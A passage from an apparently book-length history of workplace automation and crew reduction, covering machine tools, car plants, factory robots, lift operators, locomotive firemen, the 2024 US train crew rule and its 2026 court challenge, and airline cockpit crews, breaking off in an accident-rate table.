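Historians disagreed sharply about *Forces of Production*, Noble's 1984 book on the subject. *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial in the journal Technology and Culture, records that most academic reviews were positive. But the labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, accused him of dogmatism and thought he had overlooked a difference between what the military and industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the research, complained that Noble was careless about chronology and neglected economic explanations.

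B. Kuttner, who ran a company that dealt in numerical control systems, raised a practical objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He wrote that the typical user was a small workshop making batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees held 60% of all numerically controlled machines. The survey undercuts Kuttner's claim about the typical user, but not his observations of small shops. Fallows also doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills workers, and he expected Kuttner's description to become more typical as prices fell.

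Prices did fall, largely because of Japan. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how Japanese makers in the late 1960s left out the costly sensors that checked the position of the cutting tool. Their machines were not precise enough for aircraft but suited the makers' main customers, which were small and medium-sized firms. By 1981 Japan supplied more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes. This fits Noble's point that customers influence how machines are designed, but weakens his suggestion that numerical control naturally favoured big companies.

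The evidence on skill is still divided. *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst 2019) finds substantial deskilling since the 1950s, which the usual comparison of office workers with production workers had hidden. Boustan and colleagues cite one study in which shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, and another in which plants with the new tools demanded more skill from the operators they hired. These findings can both be true if there were fewer machinists and the remaining operators had more to learn.

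### How many jobs the new tools took

Numerical control spread much more slowly than its promoters had predicted. Noble reported in 1979 that fewer than 2% of American machine tools had it, and that the predicted fully automatic metalworking factories did not exist. Cheap microprocessors sped up its adoption from the mid-1970s.

Boustan and colleagues measured the effect using the fact that some tools were easier to computerise than others. Lathes, for example, were computerised earlier than grinding machines. They recorded which tools each American industry owned in 1958, before the technology spread, and tracked how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exports of each type became computer-controlled. This measure of exposure did not depend on which American firms were doing well. Aircraft makers were heavily exposed and car makers less so.

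A ten-percentage-point rise in exposure, about the gap between those two industries in 1990, was associated with a rise of about 9% in output per worker and a fall of about 11% in production jobs. Total employment in the industry fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance. Jobs for college graduates increased.

Displaced workers did better than handloom weavers had. In the affected areas, growth in other manufacturing and in shops and wholesaling made up for the metalworking jobs that men lost, and some workers returned to college. The job losses fell mainly on non-union workers. Boustan and colleagues suggest that unionised firms either adopted the machines later or cut jobs more gradually. Unions here seem to have protected their members for a time without stopping the technology.

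### General Motors and the plant that Toyota ran

In the 1980s General Motors made a much bolder attempt to take people out of factories. Under its chairman, Roger Smith, it spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment, and in 1982 it set up a robot company with the Japanese firm Fanuc. The carmaker's showpiece, the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Some of the painting robots sprayed each other, and the company had to send cars to an older factory for repainting. Its share of the American car market fell from about 45% to about 35% over the decade.

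Meanwhile General Motors had a very different plant at Fremont, California. It had closed the plant in 1982 after years of bad labour relations, and the plant reopened in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota managed, with most of the old workforce and the same union. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), the book that made "lean production" famous, James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with other plants.

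| | General Motors, Framingham (1986) | Toyota, Takaoka (1986) | NUMMI, Fremont (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Average stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

Framingham, in Massachusetts, was a conventional plant with little of Smith's new equipment, so the table shows how much a different way of organising people could achieve and doesn't measure the effect of the robots. The book's wider survey of assembly plants is better evidence of that effect. In the most automated plant, in Europe, machines did 48% of assembly steps, but the plant needed 70% more labour for a standard set of tasks than the most efficient plant, in Japan, where machines did 34%. Automation did save labour on average, but it accounted for only about a third of the difference in productivity between plants.

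### Tesla in 2018

Tesla repeated part of this experience with the Model 3, in the same building at Fremont, which it had bought in 2010. Elon Musk planned a factory so automated that he called it an "alien dreadnought", and aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla made 2,425 Model 3s in the last quarter of that year. In March 2018, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein warned that Tesla was trying to automate final assembly, which other car makers had tried before pulling back.

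The following month Musk conceded on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that was supposed to carry parts to the line. It also built another assembly line, with simpler equipment and more people, under a large tent beside the factory. The company reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June.

Musk's admission is unusually good evidence because he had strong reasons not to make it. But automation at Fremont failed mainly in transporting parts and in final assembly, where workers fit flexible parts such as wiring and trim. Robots continued to do most of the welding there, as they do in nearly every large car plant.

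### Why too much automation can cost more

Variation in the parts is one cause. A robot that follows a fixed path needs every part to be the right shape and in the right place. A person fitting a slightly warped panel or a tangled cable adjusts without thinking, while a robot may jam or carry on and produce a defective car.

Stoppages make a long automated line expensive. Suppose a line has 100 automatic stations in a row, each works 99% of the time, they fail independently, and there is no stock of half-finished cars between them. The line runs only when every station does, which is about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising each station to 99.9% brings the line up to about 90%. So a robot that looks excellent in a demonstration may be too unreliable for a long line. Stocks between stations help, but they cost money and hide defects.

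The third drawback, which takes longer to appear, is the loss of workers' suggestions. Workers who do a job every day notice that a bracket is awkward or a step unnecessary, and at NUMMI they were expected to suggest changes, whereas a robot repeats the same step indefinitely. Musk later said that Tesla had struggled to automate the placing of some fibreglass mats in the Model 3's battery pack, and then found that the car did not need them.

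Toyota follows a rule called *jidoka*, often translated as automation with a human touch. It goes back to an automatic loom perfected in 1924 by Sakichi Toyoda, whose family founded the car company. The loom stopped by itself when a thread broke, so one worker could look after dozens and walk over only when a loom needed attention. In Toyota's car plants, a machine that detects a fault also stops and signals for help. Workers can call for help too by pulling a cord, and the line stops if the team cannot fix the problem in time.

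In this arrangement, the machine watches for errors, a task that Fitts's group thought people did badly, so the person does not have to. The person does not approve each action either. The weakness is that the machine can stop only for faults it can detect.

### Factory robots now

Robots have since become common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. China installed 54% of them. The federation put the total in use worldwide at about 4.7 million.

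A few factories run with almost nobody on the production floor. Fanuc has used robots to build other robots near Mount Fuji since 2001, and can leave some lines unattended for up to 30 days. Xiaomi says the phone factory it opened in Beijing in 2024 can run around the clock without production workers and make 10 million handsets a year, although engineers still maintain it. These plants make standard products that their owners can design to suit the machines. Philips' shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands had several dozen workers on each shift alongside 128 robot arms when the New York Times visited in 2012, though it is often described as nearly empty. It had about a tenth as many workers as the company's equivalent plant in China.

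Humanoid robots are meant to work in places designed for people. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for eleven months, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. By then, Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Both jobs consist of picking things up and putting them down. In January 2026 Hyundai announced that its Atlas robots would start sorting parts at its Georgia car factory in 2028 and assembling components by 2030.

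Some of the obstacles that defeated General Motors have largely gone. Its robots had very limited vision, whereas cameras and machine learning now let a robot find a part in a jumbled bin and correct its grip. Force sensors can detect when a part does not fit, and engineers can test a whole line in simulation before they build it. These advances also weaken the main technical reason for Tesla's retreat in 2018. Stoppages still add up across the stations on a line, but less so as each station gets more reliable. Citing "humans are underrated" as a permanent truth about factories repeats the mistake of readers who treated the Fitts list as permanent.

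### Robots, jobs and wages

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known estimate of robots' effect on employment in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some with many jobs in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as car making, and others with few. They measured how fast each industry was adopting robots in Europe, to avoid mistaking an American slump or boom for the effect of robots. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The American stock of robots grew by roughly that amount in the period, which implies a loss of around 400,000 jobs, a small fraction of the workforce, concentrated in a limited number of places.

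In 2021, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues reported a different result for Germany, which had many more robots per worker. Robots there reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs fully offset the loss. Boustan and colleagues note that studies of Japan have also found no effect or a positive one, and that both countries have stronger unions and job protection than the United States. The American and German results are compatible if institutions change how employers use the same machine, as they had at Lynn and Kongsberg.

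German workers who already had factory jobs were more likely to stay with their employer where robots came into use, often in a different role. Young people, however, found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers elsewhere.

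## Lift operators, locomotive firemen and train crews

Factory owners could mostly decide for themselves how many people to keep beside their machines. But lifts carry the public and freight trains run through towns, so passengers, city authorities and governments also had a say in whether someone had to be on board.

### Lift operators

The operator of an early lift drove the car with a lever, had to cut the power at the right moment to stop level with the landing, and then opened the doors by hand. In Henn's radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, the lift historian Lee Gray described businessmen jumping into a car as it left. If one tripped and lay half in and half out, the operator had no time to stop.

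Manufacturers responded with machinery that stopped the car automatically and safety bumpers on the doors. By 1900 they had a lift that needed no operator, but such lifts took about fifty years to become common.

The usual explanation is fear. People walked into the new lifts, saw nobody at the controls and walked out again to look for the operator. The industry later worked hard to reassure them, with advertisements that showed children and grandmothers riding alone and a recorded voice that told passengers to press a button for their floor. It also gave passengers a large red button to stop the car, which in effect put them on the loop.

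Fear cannot fully explain the delay, though, because residents of apartment houses were using push-button lifts long before 1950. These lifts answered one call at a time, which was enough for a few families but too slow for a skyscraper's morning rush. In tall office buildings, a dispatcher and a team of operators shared out the calls between many cars. Machines took over this work in stages. From 1924 the manufacturer Otis sold a system that stopped and levelled the car by itself while an operator still pressed the buttons. Automatic controls could not run a whole bank of busy lifts until around 1950, and Otis installed an early example in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas in 1950. The fifty-year delay is therefore overstated, because the automatic lift of 1900 could not do an office operator's job.

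Money also mattered, because developers put up few office buildings during the Depression and the Second World War, and owners had little reason to replace working lifts while operators' wages were low. Building rules probably mattered less. Some cities required an attendant in certain lifts, but apartment houses had push-button lifts, so there was no general ban on lifts without attendants.

The operators' union may have hastened the change. In 1945 New York's operators went on strike, which by Henn's account kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners then demanded lifts that could run without operators. The strike gave them a motive, but automatic lifts would probably have spread in the 1950s anyway. The controls were just becoming good enough at the time of the strike, and the Dallas building was far from the New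 York unions.

The economist James Bessen traced what had become of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the lift operator, to automation. Some other occupations had vanished because demand for them fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and a few because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

This is good evidence that automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. It is much weaker evidence about how many people lose their jobs, because an occupation stays on the list even if most of its workers have gone. Switchboard operators, for example, still had their own entry in 2010.

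### Why a diesel locomotive had a fireman

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to feed the fire, keep up the steam pressure and watch the water level in the boiler, which could explode if the water ran low. He also looked out on the left, where the long boiler blocked the view of the engineer (train driver). Diesel engines drew their own fuel and had no boiler fire to tend, so they removed most of this work, but somebody still had to look out.

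American railroads began using diesels in rail yards in 1925 and on passenger trains in 1934. The firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, began signing agreements with individual companies in 1933, and in 1937 it reached a National Diesel Agreement with nearly all of them. The agreement required a fireman on every diesel passenger train, and on freight and yard diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds. The railroads conceded little at the time, because they had very few diesels. A second National Diesel Agreement in 1950 kept the rule with slight changes.

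By then the railroads were replacing steam almost entirely, and the concession was becoming expensive. *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967), a ruling on the dispute by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, summed up the companies' view that the former loaders of wood were now "merely dead wood". In 1956 the railroads asked for the right to decide when to use firemen, then dropped the request in exchange for a three-year truce on the issue.

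### The railroads' campaign against featherbedding

When the truce ended in November 1959, the railroads demanded an unrestricted right to run freight and yard diesels without firemen. They backed the demand with a publicity campaign against "featherbedding", the critics' word for keeping or paying workers whose tasks are no longer needed. Time's 1962 article *Railroads* reported their claim that featherbedding of all kinds cost them $500 million a year. The unions had reason to resist, since railroad employment had fallen from 2 million in 1920 to 780,000 in 1960.

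Firemen were the most famous example, but the pay rules were just as odd. Railroads paid crews by distance as well as time, so an engineer on a fast run could make $39.95 in four hours while one on a slow train made $34.33 in ten.

In 1960 the two sides agreed to let a Presidential Railroad Commission study the problem. It had five members from the railroads, five from the unions and five from outside the industry. After 96 days of hearings, the five outside members recommended in February 1962 that the railroads gradually eliminate more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. They thought firemen still made fast passenger trains safer. Dismissed men were to get up to 60% of their wages for three years and most of the cost of retraining. The railroads accepted the report reluctantly. The union members complained that it treated "living men as pieces of rolling stock".

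Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), a panel that President Kennedy appointed to head off a strike, found that the railroads and the unions were closer to agreement than their slogans suggested. Firemen on freight diesels kept a lookout on the left, passed signals to the engineer, and found and fixed faults in the locomotive. The railroads did not deny that most of this work was needed. They argued that the front brakeman, who usually also rode in the cab, could share the work with the engineer. The unions hinted that the railroads could do without a fireman on some daytime yard and branch-line jobs.

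### The award of 1963

Negotiations failed again, and on 28 August 1963 Congress passed a law sending the dispute to binding arbitration, the first time it had done so with a labour dispute in peacetime. Arbitration Board 282 had three public members, two railroad members and two union members. That November it ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", as quoted in Time. The railroads could list jobs for elimination, and the union could keep firemen on 10% of the crews, chosen for safety or because the work would otherwise be too heavy.

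The arbitrators, however, found no evidence for the charge, "frequently and irresponsibly made", that firemen did nothing useful. They concluded only that the work did not require a separate person on every train.

They also softened the effect on the firemen. A Harvard Crimson editorial that December expected the railroads to dismiss only 3,500 of about 40,000 firemen. The rest would stay until they died, retired, quit or were offered a comparable job. The editorial still criticized the unions for refusing to accept the findings of all eleven impartial experts on the three panels.

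Those experts' judgment is the best evidence on the case, since the railroads and the union both had a lot of money at stake. The experts took the safety argument seriously enough to keep firemen on passenger trains and to let the union keep them on some freight crews.

### After the award expired

Congress disliked imposing arbitration, so it limited the award to two years. In that time the railroads eliminated about 18,000 firemen's jobs, roughly 60% of those the award covered. When the award expired on 31 March 1966, the union declared that the 1950 agreement was back in force and struck twelve railroads. A court stopped the strikes within days.

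The courts eventually barred the railroads from using the expired award to cut more jobs, but did not restore the jobs already cut. The D.C. Circuit also held that the railroads had broken their duty to bargain with the firemen over what would follow the award.

The union then tried to show that the cuts had made trains more dangerous. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), another presidential panel, heard the union's expert witnesses link rising accident rates to the loss of firemen, while the railroads' witnesses saw little or no connection. The union's evidence did not persuade the panel. An obvious problem with it is that many railroads were short of money in those years and put off repairing their track, and worn rails can derail a train regardless of how many people are in the cab.

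The panel also heard the railroads' estimate that cutting firemen's jobs had saved them more than $1 billion in six years. Restoring the 18,000 jobs would have cost another $233 million a year, or about $13,000 per job, and raised their total spending on firemen to about two-thirds of the industry's 1969 net operating income.

A settlement finally became possible at the start of 1969, when the firemen's union merged with three others, including the main brakemen's union, to form the United Transportation Union. Because the new union represented both jobs, it could agree to combine them. The two sides settled most of the terms in 1970, then disagreed over portable radios. Emergency Board No. 177 recommended that the railroads hire no more firemen and let the existing ones keep their jobs until they left. Firemen whom the 1963 award had pushed into worse jobs would get one chance, on what the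 negotiators called "Sadie Hawkins Day", to choose again in order of seniority.

In July 1972, 35 years after the National Diesel Agreement of 1937, the union and the railroads signed an agreement along these lines. The job ended gradually, as protected firemen stayed on and the title survived for some years, largely as a training grade for future engineers.

The firemen did much better than the croppers or the handloom weavers, although the machine had removed more of their original work. They had a contract, signed before the new technology spread, and they could stop the country's freight. Delay also had a value of its own, because a man of 45 in 1937 could retire before the dispute was over. (Airline flight engineers fought a similar battle, with some of the same language.)

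### From five people to two

One argument for dropping the fireman from freight trains had been that the front brakeman was also in the cab. Over the next three decades the railroads removed most of the brakemen too. The crew of a typical American train fell from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the latest ruling on crew size. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

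Each cut to train crews was easier to defend because someone else remained on the crew. That argument no longer works once only one person is left, and the current dispute is about whether railroads may reduce crews to one.

Crew size became an urgent issue in July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train on a slope for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled into the town. A second crew member might have caught the mistake, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that the size of the crew had contributed to the accident.

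The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws that required larger crews. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency restarted the rulemaking.

### The rule of 2024

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) took effect that June and requires at least two crew members to travel with a train. Some tourist, passenger and other operations are exempt, and freight railroads can still use one-person crews in some circumstances. The second crew member does not have to be in the cab or approve anything the engineer does.

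| Freight operation | What a one-person crew requires |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railroad, in place for at least two years | Notice to the agency and set safety measures, even with hazardous materials |
| Small or regional railroad, new, without hazardous materials | Notice and the same safety measures |
| Small or regional railroad, new, with hazardous materials | The agency's approval |
| Largest railroads | The agency's approval |

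To get approval, a railroad must show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew, which is a test of equivalent level of safety. The railroad must also submit a detailed risk assessment, and the public can comment on the application.

One of the safety measures is an alerter, a device in the cab that detects activity at the controls. If the engineer does nothing for a set time (about two minutes at low speed), the alerter sounds an alarm, then stops the train if there is still no response. The machine monitors the person, as Fitts's group had suggested.

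The agency gave several safety grounds for the rule.

- **Physical tasks.** A second person can set hand brakes on a stopped train, or help to clear a level crossing so that an ambulance can get through. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes all of this harder.
- **Human error.** Between 2013 and 2022 the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles, an increase of 41%. A second person may notice a mistake or take over from someone who falls ill.
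- **Unproven technology.** Positive train control, which can stop a train before a collision or an overspeed derailment, still suffered failures and outages. The agency also listed eight safety functions of a conductor that it does not perform.
- **Experience.** One former engineer testified that the horn and bell had failed to move a small child off the track. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and he credited the conductor with saving the child's life.

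The accident figures are the weakest of these grounds. Vantuono noted in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that none of the largest railroads ran one-person crews, because their labour agreements did not allow it. So most of the rise in accidents probably happened on trains with at least two people on board. The rise may be a reason for caution about any big change, but it does not show that a second person prevents accidents. The agency itself said it lacked the data to put a money value on the rule's benefits.

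The case for a second crew member is stronger when it is based on physical tasks, because it then depends less on statistics. An engineer alone in the cab cannot also be two miles back along the train, and software in the locomotive does not change that. But a railroad could have a conductor follow in a road vehicle, or use brakes that a machine can set, so this argument supports having somebody available more strongly than having them on the train.

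### The railroads' case and the ruling

Lassen's *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* (2024) reports that the Association of American Railroads immediately called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary". Six railroads and two trade associations took the agency to court. They argued that a safety rule had to be necessary, and that nobody had shown one-person crews to be less safe. They also said the agency had reversed its 2019 position without a good explanation and had ignored the wages that smaller crews would save. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1* objects that the rule will discourage railroads from introducing safer and more efficient technology.

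On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge by two to one. Judge Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that an agency does not need "gold-standard quantitative data" before it acts. Major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and waiting for statistical certainty would mean waiting until enough trains had crashed to provide it. The majority also thought that the agency did not have to explain abandoning the 2019 decision, which was no longer its policy because another court had struck it down.

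Judge Branch dissented. She pointed out that the agency had not identified a single accident caused by a train having one crew member instead of two, and had relied on the idea that two are better than one. It also had not explained how longer trains or new technology made one-person crews in particular more dangerous.

She also objected to the agency's cost estimate. The agency put the cost of the rule at $6.6 million over ten years and counted no extra wages, since the largest railroads already had two people on their trains. She argued that the rule would make little difference to those railroads unless they were going to cut their crews, in which case it would cost them the wages they would have saved. The majority replied that they could still save those wages by proving that one person was as safe as two. The railroads called that test "virtually impossible to satisfy", and the majority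 said they had not supported the claim. An application from a large railroad would be the obvious way to test that claim.

American courts defer heavily to agencies on technical questions. The majority asked only whether this agency had acted reasonably and explained itself, and did not find that two people are safer than one. In September the railroad groups asked the full court to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported, and the request still appeared to be pending in early December.

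As with the firemen, the union's safety claim also supports its members' interest in keeping their jobs. More than 98% of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule, but that is little evidence about accidents, since the comments came from people who cared enough to write. Unlike in 1963, the neutral body has so far favored keeping the second person, at least until a railroad proves its case.

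### Trains with nobody on board

Many metro lines run with no staff on the train. In 2018, the public transport association UITP counted more than 1,000 kilometres of such lines in 42 cities. Most were automatic from the day they opened. This is easier than removing drivers from a working railway, because nobody has to lose a job and engineers can design the stations around the trains.

Paris Line 1 is the best-known conversion. It opened in 1900 and is the oldest line in the city's metro and one of the busiest. The operator, RATP, had run Line 14 without drivers since 1998. On Line 1, RATP first fitted doors along the platform edges to keep people and objects off the track, doing much of the work at night to keep the line open. The first driverless trains entered service in November 2011 and shared the track with trains with drivers. By the end of 2012 all the trains were driverless. RATP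 had negotiated the change with its unions and moved the drivers to other lines or other jobs, including supervising the automatic trains from a control room.

The conversion also reduced the disruption a strike could cause. During the transport strikes of December 2019, Lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the Paris metro was shut or badly disrupted. After 1945, New York's building owners had wanted similar protection from strikes.

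A metro can run without a crew more easily than a freight railway can. Its trains are short and nearly identical, its track is closed to everyone else, and staff can usually reach a stranded train quickly from the next station. An American freight train may break down many miles from help, and the national network has roughly 200,000 level crossings.

These differences make the work harder to automate, but not impossible. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains about 2.4 kilometres long with nobody on board since 2018, while people monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. But the American dispute is about safety on lines that pass through towns, and Rio Tinto's railway provides only limited evidence on that because it crosses a thinly populated region and carries mainly ore.

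## How airline cockpits went from five people to two

Airliners lost about as many crew members as American freight trains did. On an ocean crossing in the 1940s, the cockpit might hold two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. It now holds two pilots, although very long flights carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting. An aircraft's *crew complement* is the number and kind of crew members required to operate it. Airlines removed the radio operator and the navigator with fairly little dispute, but the conflict over the flight engineer's job led to more than thirty years of strikes, hearings and arbitration. Some companies now want to use only one pilot for at least part of the flight.

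### What the three lost crew members did

Early long-range radio carried speech badly, so a radio operator sent and received messages in Morse code and kept the equipment tuned. On some aircraft the pilot could not reach the set. Once voice radio was clear and simple enough, the pilots spoke to ground stations themselves.

The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over open sea by measuring the height of the sun or stars with a sextant and estimating the distance flown from the aircraft's speed, its heading and the wind. From about 1960 airlines could use Doppler radar instead, which measures speed over the ground by bouncing radio waves off the surface. Inertial navigation followed around 1970. It measures every acceleration since departure and adds them up to give a position, which a pilot can read off a display.

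The first flight engineers were flying mechanics. Pan American Airways began carrying them in 1933 because many Latin American airfields had nobody who could repair an aircraft. By the 1940s the engineer worked mostly with instruments, sitting at a separate panel to adjust the engines and watch the fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure. Jet engines needed less adjustment than large piston engines, and automatic systems took over much of the other work. Manufacturers then moved the remaining controls within either pilot's reach, so the pilots took on part of the engineer's job, much as the remaining crew had on freight trains.

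### A rule based on weight

Nick Komons, the historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traced the early disputes in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981). Before 1931, US rules let an airliner fly with one pilot. When officials proposed a compulsory copilot for three-engine aircraft in 1930, an airline executive replied that his flights averaged seven or so passengers and that a crew of four would be "an economic absurdity". The government withdrew the proposal, then brought in a narrower rule in October 1931. It required a copilot if an airliner could carry 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds, or if it had at least eight passenger seats and its pilot flew five hours or more in a day. Few aircraft were that large at first, but most new airliners soon were. Some form of this rule has required two pilots on American airliners for the 95 years since.

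After the Second World War, pilots argued that the new four-engine airliners were too much for two people to handle. They counted the instruments, levers and switches that needed a pilot's attention, and found 188 in the two-engine DC-3 and 445 in the DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but its flight engineer handled 395 of them, leaving 234 for the pilots. This count is a poor measure of workload, because a pilot may use one switch once a flight and another every few minutes.

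Several fatal crashes in early 1947 strengthened the pilots' case. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry, and in April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board followed the inquiry's advice and required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

Komons calls this rule arbitrary because workload depends on the design of the cockpit, which has little to do with the aircraft's weight. None of the crashes had been caused by the lack of a flight engineer. Most had involved the DC-4, which was exempt because it weighed 73,000 pounds. The Board probably exempted it to limit the cost to airlines. American Airlines protested that an engineer would have nothing to do in a DC-6, which had no engineer's panel. The Board answered that he could sit in the spare seat and provide an extra pair of eyes. From that seat, he could not reach any of the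 controls said to be overloading the pilots.

### The featherbird

The Board also declined to say whether flight engineers should be mechanics or pilots. Eight airlines followed Pan American and used mechanics, four used pilots, and United used both. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) refused to admit the mechanics, who joined a rival union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. At one airline, relations became so bitter that crews chalked lines on the cockpit floor to show who was responsible for what.

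Jets made the rivalry worse. A Boeing 707 or a DC-8 could do the work of five DC-6s but needed no more pilots than a single DC-6, so pilots feared for their jobs. In 1956, shortly before the first American jets entered service, ALPA adopted a policy that every crew member on a jet must be a qualified pilot. It cited safety reasons, including that a third pilot could replace one of the other two in an emergency. Komons thinks the union wanted pilots to take the engineers' jobs.

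American Airlines did not want to dismiss its engineers, but it could not afford a strike that grounded its expensive new jets. It signed agreements with both unions and put a fourth man, a pilot, in the cockpit. Other airlines did the same. The fourth man, soon nicknamed the "featherbird", sat in the observer's seat on full pay with no meaningful duties.

Removing the featherbird took nearly six years of labour disputes and a commission appointed by President Kennedy. ALPA's members helped by crossing the engineers' picket lines and taking their seats. By the end, pilots held the third seat at all but four US airlines. The featherbird is one of the clearest cases of featherbedding on record, clearer than the locomotive fireman, who still had to keep a lookout. He owed his seat to a contest between pilots and engineers, and no machine had yet threatened to replace either group in that seat.

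### One aircraft, two crew sizes

In 1965, the FAA replaced the weight rule, which had been in place for 17 years, with a workload test. A manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, manage the aircraft's systems and make command decisions. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

ALPA still wanted three people in the 737, but whether it got them depended on the airline. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives the chronology. Arbitrators ruled in 1970 that United must use three. A year later another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two, because it flew in good weather and light traffic. At Wien, an Alaskan airline, an arbitrator chose three in 1973. The pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company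 cut the crew to two, and in 1979 a presidential board persuaded them to accept the change. By then United and Western were the only US airlines flying the 737 with three. As at the Lynn and Kongsberg factories, labour relations explained the difference.

### The arguments in 1981

The dispute became urgent in August 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with digital flight controls, to fly with two pilots. Boeing was also planning two-person cockpits for its 757 and 767. ALPA objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan asked three people to settle the question within 120 days. The chairman, John McLucas, had run the FAA. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf was an Air Force general.

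ALPA and the flight engineers' union mostly argued that a third person provided an extra margin of safety, not that two-person crews were unsafe. They said a third person could take on some of the work when it suddenly increased, look out for other aircraft, and help if a pilot fell ill. The unions also thought that automatic systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and sometimes added work. ALPA accepted that a third person might one day become unnecessary if conditions improved.

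Manufacturers, airlines and many other pilots replied that two-person crews had at least as good a record as three-person crews. They argued that automation had removed most of the third person's work and that someone with little to do becomes bored and distracts the others. The flight engineer's seat also had a restricted view, which limited the engineer's usefulness as a lookout.

McLucas and his colleagues declined to dismiss either side as self-interested. They reasoned that unnecessary wages could ruin an airline and cost pilots their jobs, and that crashes would ruin it too. That is fair, but people who all want to avoid crashes can still disagree about how much a small reduction in risk is worth, and wages and profits are likely to affect their judgment on that question.

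### How the Task Force investigated

The three members borrowed most of their experts from NASA and the Air Force to keep the technical work independent of both sides. They visited manufacturers and aviation authorities in the United States and Europe, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, tried a simulator of the 767's systems, and held ten days of public hearings.

Pilots tended to trust the crew size they knew. Those used to three-person crews doubted that two-person crews were as safe, while those used to two-person crews saw no such difference. This made expert opinion less helpful in judging safety. The same caution applies to the opinions of today's airline pilots, since nearly all of them have spent their careers in two-person cockpits.

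Experiments were not much better as evidence. In a trial United and ALPA ran on the 737, the third crew member spotted more traffic than either pilot. McLucas and colleagues gave this little weight because everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the result. They also rejected the unions' idea of testing each new aircraft with both crew sizes. Training, personality and cockpit design all affect performance, and they doubted that any practical experiment could isolate the effect of a third crew member.

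The manufacturer's own tests had weaknesses too. Douglas measured workload mainly by timing pilots' physical tasks, and it conceded that this left out mental effort. Douglas and the FAA also flew the DC-9-80 on mock airline schedules for three days at a time, simulating failures and a pilot falling ill. All the crews judged the aircraft safe for two pilots, but ALPA pointed out that the crews had made many errors even though the workload was never high. The Task Force accepted some of these criticisms but found that nobody had a better method.

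### The accident rates

The remaining evidence was the accident record, from which the Task Force collected 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them, and these count as crew-related.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
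| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

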